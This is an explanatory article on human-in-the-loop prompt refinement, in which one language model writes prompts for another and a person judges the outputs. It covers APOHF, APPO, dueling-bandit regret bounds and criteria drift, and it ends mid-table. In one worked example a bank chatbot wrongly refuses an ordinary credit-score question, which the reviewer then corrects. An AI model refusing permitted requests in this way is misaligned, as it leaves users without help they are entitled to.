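# Human-in-the-loop prompt refinement: one language model writes prompts for another and a person judges the results

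## How the procedure works

Human-in-the-loop prompt refinement is a way to get a language model to do a task as a particular person or organisation wants, without retraining the model. A *writer model* drafts the prompt, which is the part of a language model's input that contains the instructions. A *target model* uses the prompt to do the task, and a person, the *reviewer*, judges the output. The writer model then revises the prompt based on that judgement, and the cycle repeats. Papers also call the writer an optimizer, prompter or advisor, and the target a task model, solver or executor. One commercial model can fill both roles in separate calls.

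Most people who write prompts already do something similar by hand. Wolfe, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describes ordinary prompt writing as an optimization problem in which a person acts as the optimizer by changing the wording, testing it and keeping the better version. In human-in-the-loop refinement, a model does the rewording and a person still judges the results. Much of the disagreement in this field concerns how much of the judging people should do.

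### One round

A round starts from a description of the task, which can be a sentence of plain English, a rough first prompt or a few worked examples. The writer model uses this description to produce one or more candidate prompts. The target model runs each candidate on some inputs, and the reviewer judges the outputs. The writer model then receives the current prompt and the judgement, and writes a revision. Finally, a person or an automated process decides whether the revision replaces the old prompt.

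Working systems add steps to this basic procedure. In the system described in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), a model first invents inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. The reviewer marks a response as incorrect and gives a reason, either in their own words or by choosing one of two that a model suggests. The system then generates three similar inputs so that the reviewer can check whether the reason holds beyond the single case. After this check, a model proposes a revised prompt, which the reviewer accepts, edits or rejects. The target model runs every stored test case again under the new prompt, and the reviewer sees the old and new responses side by side.

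A revision may not improve the prompt, so the procedure needs a rule for keeping or discarding it. The simplest rule is to let the reviewer decide. Lee and Kahng's interface also shows the accuracy of each prompt version on the stored cases, and the reviewer can go back to an earlier version. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) replaces the reviewer with a judge model, a language model that compares outputs, and keeps every revision in a pool. On its instruction-following tasks, it then selects the first prompt whose outputs pass all checks in all 20 runs or, if there is none, the prompt with the highest pass rate.

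### An example in two rounds

Take an invented case. A forum wants a model to hide personal attacks on its members and leave harsh criticism alone. (Lee and Kahng gave the participants in their user study nearly this task, with a student forum as one of the two settings.) The forum's moderator acts as reviewer. From a one-line description the writer model drafts this prompt:

> Hide any comment that is hostile or insulting. Show every other comment.

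The target model applies it to three comments.

| Comment | Output | Moderator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "This budget is garbage. Did anyone check the sums?" | Hide | Wrong: harsh, but about the budget |
| "Marta, you are an idiot." | Hide | Right |
| "Bless her, Marta tries. Next time let a grown-up do the sums." | Show | Wrong: it belittles Marta, politely |

The two mistakes run in opposite directions, so making the prompt stricter or laxer would fix one and leave the other. The draft drew the line by tone, and the moderator draws it by target. With the moderator's reasons in hand, the writer model revises:

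> Hide a comment that attacks a person's intelligence, character or appearance, even in polite or joking words. Show a comment that attacks a proposal, a decision or a piece of work, however harsh the words.

Under this prompt the target model gets all three comments right, and the moderator keeps it.

The second round brings three new comments. The target model shows "Worst meeting in years", correctly. It hides "Marta's summary leaves out half the costs, which was careless", and the moderator objects that carelessness over one summary is a fair thing to complain about. It shows "Only a moron could have written this plan", and the moderator objects again, since the insult lands on the plan's author. The second prompt has now handled four comments out of six correctly. The writer model adds two sentences to it:

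> Remarks on how a member did a particular job count as criticism of the work. An insult to whoever made the work counts as a personal attack.

On the rerun, the third prompt gets five out of six. Both of the new mistakes are gone, but the target model now shows the comment about letting a grown-up do the sums, which can be read as a remark on how Marta did a job. This is a regression, meaning an input that the target model handled correctly before the revision and gets wrong after it. Whether to keep the third prompt depends on the rule. A rule based on the number of correct results would keep it, since five is more than four. A rule that forbids regressions would reject it, and so might a moderator who thinks showing a sneer at a member is worse than hiding a fair complaint. A moderator who reran only the three new comments would see a perfect score and miss the regression.

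### What the reviewer supplies and what the reviewer sees

The moderator in the example gave a verdict and a reason. Reviewers can give feedback in at least five forms:

- A label, which marks a single output as good or bad.
- A preference, which picks the better of two outputs without a score or a reason. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, build their whole method on this.
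- A critique, which puts into words what is wrong with an output and why.
- A direct edit, where the reviewer changes the prompt personally.
- Written criteria, which state in advance what a good output looks like. Singhal and colleagues need only these and a starting prompt.

Different kinds of feedback carry very different amounts of information. In the forum example, a label is nearly enough to correct a single case, because there are only two possible outputs and ruling one out leaves the other. But the label doesn't show which rule the moderator has in mind. If a person marks a two-page summary as bad, the writer model also has to guess what the mistake was. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, a commercial version of the loop, accepted good/bad ratings, written critiques and the results of automatic graders, and OpenAI advised customers to supply ratings and specific critiques together. OpenAI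 scheduled the version that learns from such data for shutdown on November 30, 2026. Its companion guide, *Getting started with datasets*, adds that a subject-matter expert should do the annotating if the prompt's owner is not one.

Some systems combine most of these kinds of feedback. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets people build filters for social-media comments. The filter classifies each comment five times. Users first label comments on which the five results disagree, because those are the most likely to expose an ambiguity in the prompt. Later they pick which mistakes to fix, correct a model's explanation of why a mistake happened, choose between candidate revisions, or rewrite the filter's description.

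Designs also differ in whether the reviewer may read the prompt. Lin and colleagues show the user two responses and nothing else. Singhal and colleagues deliberately keep both prompts from their judge model so that it judges each prompt only by its output. The same reasoning applies to a human reviewer, since a prompt full of instructions to be fair can still lead a model to hide the wrong comments. Wang and colleagues, like Lee and Kahng, show the reviewer the prompt and invite changes, which can help catch problems earlier. A moderator who read the third forum prompt might have noticed, before any comment revealed it, that the phrase "how a member did a particular job" allows a good deal of sneering.

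### One output or thousands

Some people refine a prompt to get a single output, such as a picture, a letter or a summary of one document. Lin and colleagues test their method on image generation, where a user keeps comparing results until they like one. Once the reviewer approves the result, nobody needs to run the prompt again.

The forum's prompt is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the target model receives before every input. Lee and Kahng describe the usual arrangement as a template in which the user's text follows a fixed instruction. Automatic methods such as GEPA also search for one prompt of this kind. The reviewer judges only a sample of outputs, but the forum will rely on the prompt for comments that no moderator has looked at. Although the two loops look alike on the screen, approval therefore means much less for a system prompt than for a single letter, where the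 reviewer judges the product itself.

### Why the weights stay fixed

The loop does not change the target model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and produce its behaviour. If the refined prompt is removed, the model behaves as it did before.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on human judgements, people compare outputs, and a training process adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of output they preferred more likely. Lin and colleagues note that their method also learns from human preferences but changes only the model's input. The loop's result is a page of text that people can read, whereas what a model learns through RLHF is spread over numbers that nobody can read off.

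Prompting, unlike training, does not require access to a model's weights. Many developers reach a model only through a company's interface and cannot alter its weights, or can do so only on the company's terms. Lee and Kahng interviewed only five practitioners, but most of them preferred prompting to training anyway because it was faster and cheaper. From January 6, 2027, even existing users of OpenAI's self-serve training service will not be able to start new training jobs.

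The target model's weights are fixed, but its provider can retire the model. Singhal and colleagues refined their prompts for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to retire on January 14, 2027. Anyone who depends on those prompts will then have to move them to a different model. The best wording for one model is often not the best for another, so the reviewer has to test the prompts again before approving them for the new model.

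### Where the method came from

People first wrote prompts by hand, then researchers automated the work, and later methods brought back some human judgment. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. A model received a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and proposed instructions that might link them, and a program scored each instruction by how well the target model then did. The winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection. In ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), a model described in words what was wrong with a prompt, based on the errors it produced, and edited the prompt to fix it. A search then carried the best few candidates forward. OPRO, from *Large Language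 Models as Optimizers* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), showed the writer model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. On school mathematics problems, its best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step". All three methods relied on an automatic score, which in practice required examples with known answers. Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that people using a model for their own purposes seldom have such a score. They replaced it with human choices, although a program simulated the human in their instruction-writing experiments. Wang and colleagues, and then Lee and Kahng, used real people.

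### Three meanings of "guarantee"

When the procedure runs on its own, the prompt does not get better with every round. Yang and colleagues note that new prompts do not steadily improve on earlier ones. Pryzant and colleagues tried AutoGPT, an early agent program that ran its own feedback loop, and after six rounds it had made the starting prompt worse on two of four tasks. Results can still improve overall. When Lee and Kahng ran their system with simulated reviewers who applied fixed rules, average accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 in the first round, increased more slowly to 0.591 by the seventh, and fell to 0.588 in the eighth.

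A rule for keeping revisions can guarantee that a prompt's score on a fixed set of recorded test results never falls, whatever the writer model proposes. Let S(p) be the share of those results that prompt p gets right, and let a revision p′ replace p only if S(p′) > S(p). The rule doesn't guarantee improvement in anything S doesn't measure. In the forum example, S rose from 4/6 to 5/6 while a sneer at Marta got through. OpenAI similarly warned its customers that an optimized prompt may do worse than the original on specific inputs.

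A more modest reading of the reviewer's approval is that the outputs in the test meet the standard. The procedure supports this reading best because the reviewer has looked at each output, though it is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement. It also covers only those outputs, since target models usually choose their words partly at random and the same prompt and input can produce a different output next time. For a single letter this hardly matters, because the sender can send the approved copy.

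The forum would like a guarantee about all future outputs, but no step of the round provides one, because the prompt will also be used on comments that weren't there for the reviewer to judge. In Lee and Kahng's simulation, even the eighth-round prompts produced results that differed from the simulated reviewers' judgments on about four comments in ten. The target there was probably a light model from 2025. A current one might well start higher, but a higher score on a sample still wouldn't guarantee the results on future comments.

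There are five competing views of this procedure. The first is that the reviewer should only choose between outputs, because people compare more reliably than they score. The second is that the reviewer should explain and edit, because a choice alone doesn't show the reason for it and because people often work out their standards only while looking at outputs (known as criteria drift). The third is that a model can do most of the judging while a person sets the criteria and checks the results. Biddulph and Carroll, who study prompt optimization as an alternative to reinforcement learning, represent the fourth view, that a readable prompt is safer than retraining because a person can find an unwanted strategy in the text and delete it. The fifth is that no prompt can guarantee what the target model does, because the model may not follow even a clear instruction.

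## The view that the reviewer should only choose between outputs

On this view, the reviewer should only pick the best of two or more outputs and never change the prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that users find it hard to score an output reliably but can usually say which of two they prefer. Li, Liao and Holz (2026), in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, add that people often start with only a rough idea of the picture they want, which becomes clearer as they see attempts. They also argue that if people knew the words that would produce the picture, they would have put them in the first prompt.

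### Why a choice might be more reliable than a score

Scores are unreliable partly because people use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One person gave the extreme scores, 1 or 5, to 10% of the items and another to 81%. Individual annotators' rankings matched the group's somewhat better when people compared items, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.92, than when they scored them, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.87.

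That advantage is modest, and some of it disappears when a single reviewer does all the judging, since the forum's moderator doesn't have to use a scale the same way as anyone else. But one person's scoring can shift over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) mentions such shifts and reports experiments on various tasks in which single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons.

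Choosing may also measure something slightly different from scoring. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a pair of responses on which the two methods disagreed. People who compared the responses rejected one as "a bit unnatural" next to the other, while people who scored them mostly explained why each was good. So a reviewer who compares outputs may give weight to small differences that wouldn't matter to someone who saw only one.

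### How Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback works

Lin and colleagues' program, APOHF (automated prompt optimization with human feedback), uses the writer model only at the start. In the instruction-writing experiments, ChatGPT generated 200 candidate prompts by inferring possible instructions from examples of inputs and correct outputs, five examples at a time. The program then searches only this pool.

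Let x be a prompt and u(x) its *utility*, a number for how much the reviewer values what the prompt produces. Nobody observes u(x) directly. The program sees only choices, so it needs an assumption about how choices depend on utility. It uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard model of noisy comparisons:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is a probability, and the logistic function σ turns any difference in utility into a number between 0 and 1. If two prompts have equal utility, each wins half the time. The better prompt wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3. The randomness represents inconsistency in the reviewer's choices and variation in the target model's answers to the same prompt.

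To estimate u, the program trains a small neural network, written h(x; θ), where θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The network's input is an embedding of the prompt: a list of numbers, produced by a language model, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This lets one choice count for more than the two prompts involved, because it also shifts the predictions for prompts that resemble them. After every choice the program retrains the network on all choices so far, looking for the θ that makes this quantity smallest:

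−Σ log σ(h(winner; θ) − h(loser; θ)) + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over past comparisons, and each term is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser. The last part penalizes large values in θ so that a handful of choices can't produce extreme predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Next the program picks two prompts to compare. One is the current favourite, x₁, which has the highest predicted utility in the pool. The other is a challenger, x₂, the prompt with the highest value of

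h(x; θ) + ν‖∇h(x; θ) − ∇h(x₁; θ)‖

Here ∇h(x; θ) is the gradient, which measures how the prediction for x would change if the numbers in θ changed slightly. The program calculates the distance between the two gradients using a matrix built from earlier comparisons, so the distance is large when x differs from the favourite in ways that those comparisons haven't covered. In effect, the distance measures uncertainty, and ν sets how much it counts. Statisticians call a prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty an *upper confidence bound*.

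Suppose three prompts have predicted utilities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. The prompt at 1.2 is the favourite, and it has no uncertainty relative to itself, so its total stays at 1.2. If the uncertainty terms for the other two are 0.1 and 0.9, their totals are 1.1 and 1.5, and the prompt with the lowest prediction becomes the challenger. It may well lose, but comparing it with the favourite provides more information than another comparison between similar prompts. With ν = 0, the formula would match the favourite against itself, and Lin and colleagues found that results got worse without exploration.

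The target model then runs both prompts, the reviewer picks an output, and the cycle starts again. At the end, the program retrains the network once more and reports the prompt with the highest predicted utility among those it has tried, which may not be the prompt with the most wins.

### Thirty tasks and a simulated reviewer

Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 small tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or sorting a list. They compared it with three other ways of searching the same kind of pool. Random search ignores the choices. Linear dueling bandits replace the neural network with a simpler linear formula. Double Thompson sampling trains ten networks and picks each pair partly by chance. Averaged over the 30 tasks, the prompts that APOHF reported were consistently more accurate than those from the other three. Progress on individual tasks was uneven:

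| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy later | Choices made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the second letter of a word | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Give the opposite of a word | 0.45 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 0.40 | 0.85 | 60 |
| Pick the animals out of a list | 0.00 | 0.95 | 60 |
| Name the larger of two animals | 0.30 | 1.00 | 120 |
| Label text as positive or negative | 0.00 | 0.90 | 120 |

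On the last of these tasks, the program's best prompt after 60 choices still scored zero. The winning prompt for the larger-animal task ends with "so the output would be: wildebeest shark elk pit bull manatee", a phrase left over from the examples. The prompt still scored 100%, and a reviewer who saw only outputs would not have known the phrase was there.

Lin and colleagues simulated all of these choices. They measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 examples with known answers, used that accuracy as u(x), and had a program draw each preference at random from the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. The simulated reviewer therefore behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes. Its choices also reflect 20 answers per prompt, whereas a person comparing two responses sees only one per prompt. The accuracies in the table come from the same 20 examples that generated the choices, not from a *held-out set* (inputs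 kept out of the refinement and used only for a final test).

Lin and colleagues also simulated the reviewer in their other experiments. For images, the simulated user preferred whichever one looked more like the product of a hidden target prompt. The experiments show that the search is efficient when choices follow the assumed model of preferences, but they don't test whether people's choices follow it or how noisy those choices are.

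### How many choices it takes to tell two prompts apart

If we use accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8 directly as the utilities of two prompts, the better prompt wins with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%. This is close to chance, even though most users would care about a gap in accuracy that large.

With n comparisons, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed share of wins. If one prompt wins 55% of the comparisons, that margin has to be below 0.05 to exclude 50%, which takes roughly 390 comparisons. At ten seconds each, the reviewer would need more than an hour to tell one pair of prompts apart. If the true share is 55%, 390 comparisons would give a clear result only about half the time, because the observed share often falls below 55% by chance. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the reviewer would need about 790.

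APOHF didn't face this problem in the experiments because Lin and colleagues rescaled the utility scores. They write in their appendix that they normalized the scores to a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100 (a standard deviation of 10) so that the simulated feedback would "not be too noisy". If scores of 0.6 and 0.8 lie one standard deviation apart in the pool, rescaling widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 10. The better prompt then wins more than 99.99% of the time, so one comparison is enough. For two prompts drawn at random from such a curve, the simulated reviewer picks the worse one only about 4% of the time.

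Neither scale is based on observations of people choosing. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that people agreed with each other on about 81% of pairwise choices when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, uses these figures as a benchmark. If every pair were equally hard and all the disagreement were noise, 81% agreement would mean that each person picked the better output about 89% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 2.1. A few comparisons would then usually be enough to identify the better option. But the 81% is an average that includes easy pairs. A refinement loop that works well spends its later rounds comparing prompts that are nearly equal in quality, where choices are noisiest.

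The count of 390 applies to a pair considered in isolation. APOHF doesn't have to settle each pair, because its network pools evidence from similar prompts. But when Lin and colleagues raised the noise, APOHF's lead over the other methods shrank, and at high noise all the methods did about equally well.

### APPO and its user study

Li and colleagues tested the choice-only approach with real people. They criticize APOHF because it only searches a pool of prompts fixed in advance, which is unlikely to contain one that suits an unusual request. Their own method, APPO (Adaptive Preferential Prompt Optimization), writes new prompts in every round.

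The user types a short prompt that names the objects the picture must contain. APPO shows nine images, each from a different version of the prompt, and the user selects one or more. Suppose the user likes two. The next round then combines three steps:

- Retain: the two preferred prompts stay in the set unchanged, so the best image so far remains available.
- Align: a language model compares the preferred prompts with the rejected ones, describes in words what seems to set them apart, and uses the description to write three prompts closer to the user's taste.
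- Expand: the model mixes elements of the preferred prompts and then varies the result, which gives the last four.

In the expand step, APPO makes larger changes if the aligned prompts have become very similar to the retained ones, to avoid settling too early on one style. A final check restores any object from the user's original prompt that is missing.

In APPO's align step, a language model guesses the reasons that the reviewer didn't give, whereas APOHF learns a number for each prompt.

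Li and colleagues first removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated users who selected the images closest to a hidden target description. The full method improved similarity to the target by 19.64% over paraphrasing the initial prompt. The improvement was 9.38% without expansion, 9.87% without alignment, and 14.66% without the adaptive variation. TextGrad and Self-TICK, two automatic methods for improving prompts, reached 6.45% and 8.06%. The simulated users were unusually good reviewers because they always selected the most similar images and never changed their minds.

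Sixteen people aged 24 to 28 then used APPO and three other tools. With PromptCharm, they edited prompts using suggestions and visual aids. With DSPy, they picked images and also wrote feedback, which a model used to revise the prompt. The third tool asked them clarifying questions. Each person made two images per tool, one to match a given picture and one from their own idea, and had at most ten rounds to reach a result that satisfied them.

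People using APPO were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for those using PromptCharm. DSPy took about as many rounds as APPO, but people spent significantly less time with APPO than with any other tool, excluding image generation time. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, they reported lower mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration, but no difference in time pressure. They rated their own performance higher than with PromptCharm or the clarifying questions, and about the same as with DSPy.

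The comparison with PromptCharm slightly favors APPO, because PromptCharm didn't show nine images per round as the other three tools did. The comparison with DSPy is fairer, and it suggests that people got equally satisfying pictures with less work when they didn't have to explain themselves. "Satisfying" here means that the participant pressed the button to stop. The test was also narrow, with sixteen young adults making pictures, and Li and colleagues say they want prompts for one particular output, not system prompts.

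### What dueling-bandit theory promises

Lin and colleagues took their selection rule from the theory of *dueling bandits*, named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. In the original bandit problem, a gambler wants to find the machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. In the dueling version, the gambler tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better. In prompt refinement, the candidate prompts take the place of the machines. The mathematics doesn't require a human judge, and Singhal and colleagues' PrefPO and the *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) both use a language model to pick the winner.

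The theory measures success by *regret*, the utility lost by trying prompts other than the best. Let x* be the best prompt in the pool. The regret of one round is

r = u(x*) − (u(x₁) + u(x₂))/2

If the best prompt has utility 0.9 and the reviewer compares prompts with utilities 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7, the regret of that round is 0.2. R(T) is the total regret over T rounds. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero, so in the long run almost all the prompts the program compares are about as good as the best.

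Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove a bound of this kind for a method very close to APOHF. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

R(T) ≤ (√d/κ + B√(λ/κ)) · √(Td)

The effective dimension d reflects how many different ways the candidates can vary as the network represents them. B limits how complicated the utility function can be, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty on large values. κ is the smallest slope of σ over all possible utility gaps. If d stayed constant, regret would grow with √T, and four times as many choices would halve the average regret per round. The bound is useful only if d grows more slowly than √T.

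The proof assumes a finite pool, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model or a similar one, utilities between −1 and 1, and a very wide network. APOHF's network has two layers of only 32 units. For APOHF itself, Lin and colleagues sketch an argument that assumes a linear utility function, and they describe it as intuition, not a complete analysis.

The theorem also assumes a noisier reviewer than the experiments do. It keeps utilities between −1 and 1, so even the best possible prompt beats the worst only 88% of the time. Lin and colleagues stretched the utilities in the experiments, which makes the reviewer more dependable but also flattens σ at large gaps, so κ becomes tiny and the bound very loose. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) calculate that 1/κ exceeds 22,000 when utilities run from −5 to 5. They remove κ from the bound with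 a different algorithm, which discards weak candidates each round so that later comparisons are between candidates with similar utilities.

If all the theory's assumptions hold, the reviewer's comparisons will lead to a prompt close to the best in the pool for that reviewer, but no number of comparisons can show whether that prompt is acceptable. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so they would stay the same if every prompt in the pool became worse by the same amount. The reviewer would have to say separately whether the prompt is acceptable, as people did in Li and colleagues' study when they pressed the button to stop.

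The theory also assumes that u stays the same while the reviewer works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can shift within a single task, and suggest giving recent choices more weight. There is evidence that the assumption holds better for some people than for others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at how much people's answers varied across questions on the same theme. Most people were more consistent than random answering, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, so there was no separate group of careless annotators to remove. A single fixed u is probably a fair approximation for most reviewers, but a short run of choices isn't enough to tell which reviewers it fits badly.

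### One bit per choice

The obvious objection is that a choice carries very little information, at most one bit. Noise reduces this further. When the better prompt wins 55% of the time, a choice carries less than a hundredth of a bit about which prompt is better. Without a network to pool the evidence, even a reviewer who never made a mistake would need 199 comparisons to find the best of 200 prompts, since each comparison eliminates only one.

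According to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, comparisons can give a more accurate estimate than scores if they are reliable enough, because people's scores are often noisier. If people produced both equally well, scores would be at least as informative, since anyone can turn a list of scores into a ranking but not the reverse. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses the same trade-off for equal numbers of judgments, and there too the answer depends on how much noisier the scores are. Kayal and colleagues reach a result more favourable to choices. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal candidate is of the same order as the number of numeric scores. Comparisons may still require more judgments by a large constant factor, but that factor doesn't grow as the search becomes more demanding.

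The practical reply is that choosing takes the reviewer little time. If a person can make several choices in the time it takes to write one useful comment, the two methods should be compared by information per minute, and APPO's results support this reply for pictures. The reply is weaker for the forum. Most of the time two reasonable prompts will both hide a comment or both show it, so the moderator has nothing to choose between. The second and third forum prompts gave different results on only three of the six comments. The third prompt did better on two of those and worse on the one about letting a grown-up do the sums. If the moderator thinks showing this sneer is worse than both of the other mistakes together, a tally of two to one favours the wrong prompt, because a choice doesn't record how much worse the rejected output was.

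A reviewer who can only choose between outputs also can't get something that none of them contains. People reached a satisfactory image in 30 of the 32 trials with APPO. In one of the two failures, a participant wanted Jörmungandr, the sea serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name and described a big creature with a long, coiled body. APPO offered various fantasy creatures for ten rounds and never produced the right one. In the other, a participant kept selecting images that each had one wanted feature along with several unwanted ones, and APPO couldn't work out which features the participant wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that in such cases users should be able to read and edit the prompt.

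## The view that the reviewer should explain and edit

The participant who wanted Jörmungandr went through ten rounds of unsuitable creatures with no way to tell APPO what was wrong with them. On the second view, this is a design flaw, and reviewers should be able to say why an output is wrong, take back earlier verdicts, and read and change the prompt.

The argument depends on most reviewers working out their standard only while they look at outputs. The forum's moderator, for example, had no rule about remarks on a member's work until the comment about Marta's careless summary came up.

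### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals try to define a good output using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks on a model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, and the user edits them. A second model call drafts several possible checks for each criterion, either short programs or instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks. The user's work is much like that of a reviewer in the loop, although EvalGen doesn't revise the prompt.

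All nine participants had built applications on language models. They worked with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and 100 outputs, and talked aloud while working.

The participants needed criteria to mark outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by marking outputs and asking why the bad ones were bad. Shankar and colleagues call these changes in criteria *criteria drift*. The researchers saw two kinds, both in the same five participants. Sometimes a new type of mistake led a participant to add a criterion, and sometimes a participant reinterpreted an old one. Two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were. Another noticed that the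 model sometimes listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", wasn't sure whether this broke the rule about hashtags, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Two participants also understood the hashtag rule differently. One wanted Nike left out altogether if it appeared only as a hashtag, while the other wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only the second. More marks from the first participant couldn't fix this, because all the candidate checks were based on the same reading of the rule, but one sentence of explanation probably could have. Several participants asked for EvalGen to use their written reasons when it drafted checks.

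Early verdicts can also remain after the reviewer's standard has changed. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. A program that learned from those marks would learn a standard the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle if people had more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to teachers who update a grading rubric as they find common errors in students' work. This is more an argument than a finding, since few participants had time for a second pass. If they are right, a reviewer who moves a prompt to a new target model has to reconsider what they want as well as how the prompt is worded.

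### Learning, or getting used to the outputs

Drift supports this view only if the later standard is better than the earlier one. The Nike case looks like learning, because an output exposed a gap in the rule. The proper-noun case is more worrying, because the outputs kept breaking the rule and two people relaxed it. The rule may have been too strict to begin with, but a reviewer who lowers the standard to match the outputs will think the prompt is steadily improving when it isn't.

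Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one for dietary advice on Crohn's disease. The participants then read three models' answers to each request and added to their criteria or reworded them.

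Some of the additions corrected real faults. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled both out. Others only described what was on the screen, as when an expert who had seen tidy lists asked for a bulleted list of foods. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they read any answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The criteria written by experts, lay users and language models given the same task converged on features that the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is closer to overfitting, in which a standard fits the examples at hand and little else.

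Their study can't settle the question. Nobody wrote a second list without reading the answers, so some of the new criteria may come from the extra time to think. Nobody tried the early and late lists on fresh answers either, to see which worked better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives some reason for suspicion. People in that study evaluated models' answers over three rounds. Their judgments drifted between rounds, and they tended to reward long answers with many references even when the references were doubtful.

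One way to detect drift is to have people judge the same thing twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, and one control idea appeared in both. The researchers subtracted any change in a person's rating of the control idea from that person's later ratings before testing whether the AI's ideas had improved. The forum could do something similar by slipping a few old comments into each new batch. If the moderator judges one differently the second time, they can say which verdict was mistaken.

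Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output and, if the budget allows, return afterwards to look for what they missed. Attune, the tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), instead derives scoring rules from outputs by identifying what those with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest. Writing a list in advance is useful even if the reviewer expects to change it, because the reviewer can later see which standards changed and ask why.

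### How Data-Prompt Co-Evolution uses reasons

Lee and Kahng built their system for reviewers whose standards develop as they work. They illustrate its steps with a bank's chatbot that should answer questions about finance and politely decline the rest.

1. **Finding a failure.** In one of the invented inputs, a customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses because it treats this as a question about employment.
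2. **Giving a reason.** The reviewer marks the refusal as incorrect and explains that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even if the customer also mentions a job.
3. **Trying similar cases.** If the chatbot also gets the three similar inputs wrong, the reason probably describes a general fault. If it doesn't, the reviewer can make the reason narrower.
4. **Revising the prompt.** A model proposes a new line that tells the chatbot to answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with work or housing.
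5. **Testing the revision.** The original case and the similar ones join the stored test set. When the target model reruns the set, a judge model, which receives the reviewer's earlier verdicts as examples, makes a first pass over the new responses. The reviewer can overrule it.

The third step is meant to prevent the common mistake in prompt writing of fixing one case with a rule that fits only that case. The fifth step lets the test set grow along with the reviewer's standards. But it also stores old verdicts, so a reviewer who has changed their mind needs to correct them.

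Lee and Kahng tested the parts of the system with simulated reviewers, four for a student forum and four for restaurant reviews. Each reviewer followed fixed rules. For example, one objected to any profanity or insult, while another tolerated harsh language but not threats. The system invented inputs to expose failures, and 63.5% of them did. Simply asking for inputs that would make the model fail produced failures 49.7% of the time, and asking for typical inputs produced them only 3.1% of the time. A reviewer who tested the prompt on typical comments would therefore have to read about 32 to find one mistake.

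They also tested the method without the reasons and the similar cases. Accuracy on 20 held-out comments started at 0.403, and one round raised it to 0.428 without those two steps and to 0.502 with them. This is the most direct evidence that explanations improve the prompt, although it doesn't show which of the two steps caused the extra gain. The simulated reviewers had an advantage over people, because the reason they gave was always the actual rule behind their verdict.

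### Diminishing returns

In a longer simulation, Lee and Kahng ran eight rounds in a row, with ten runs for each reviewer and setting. The average accuracy on the held-out comments was:

| Round | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
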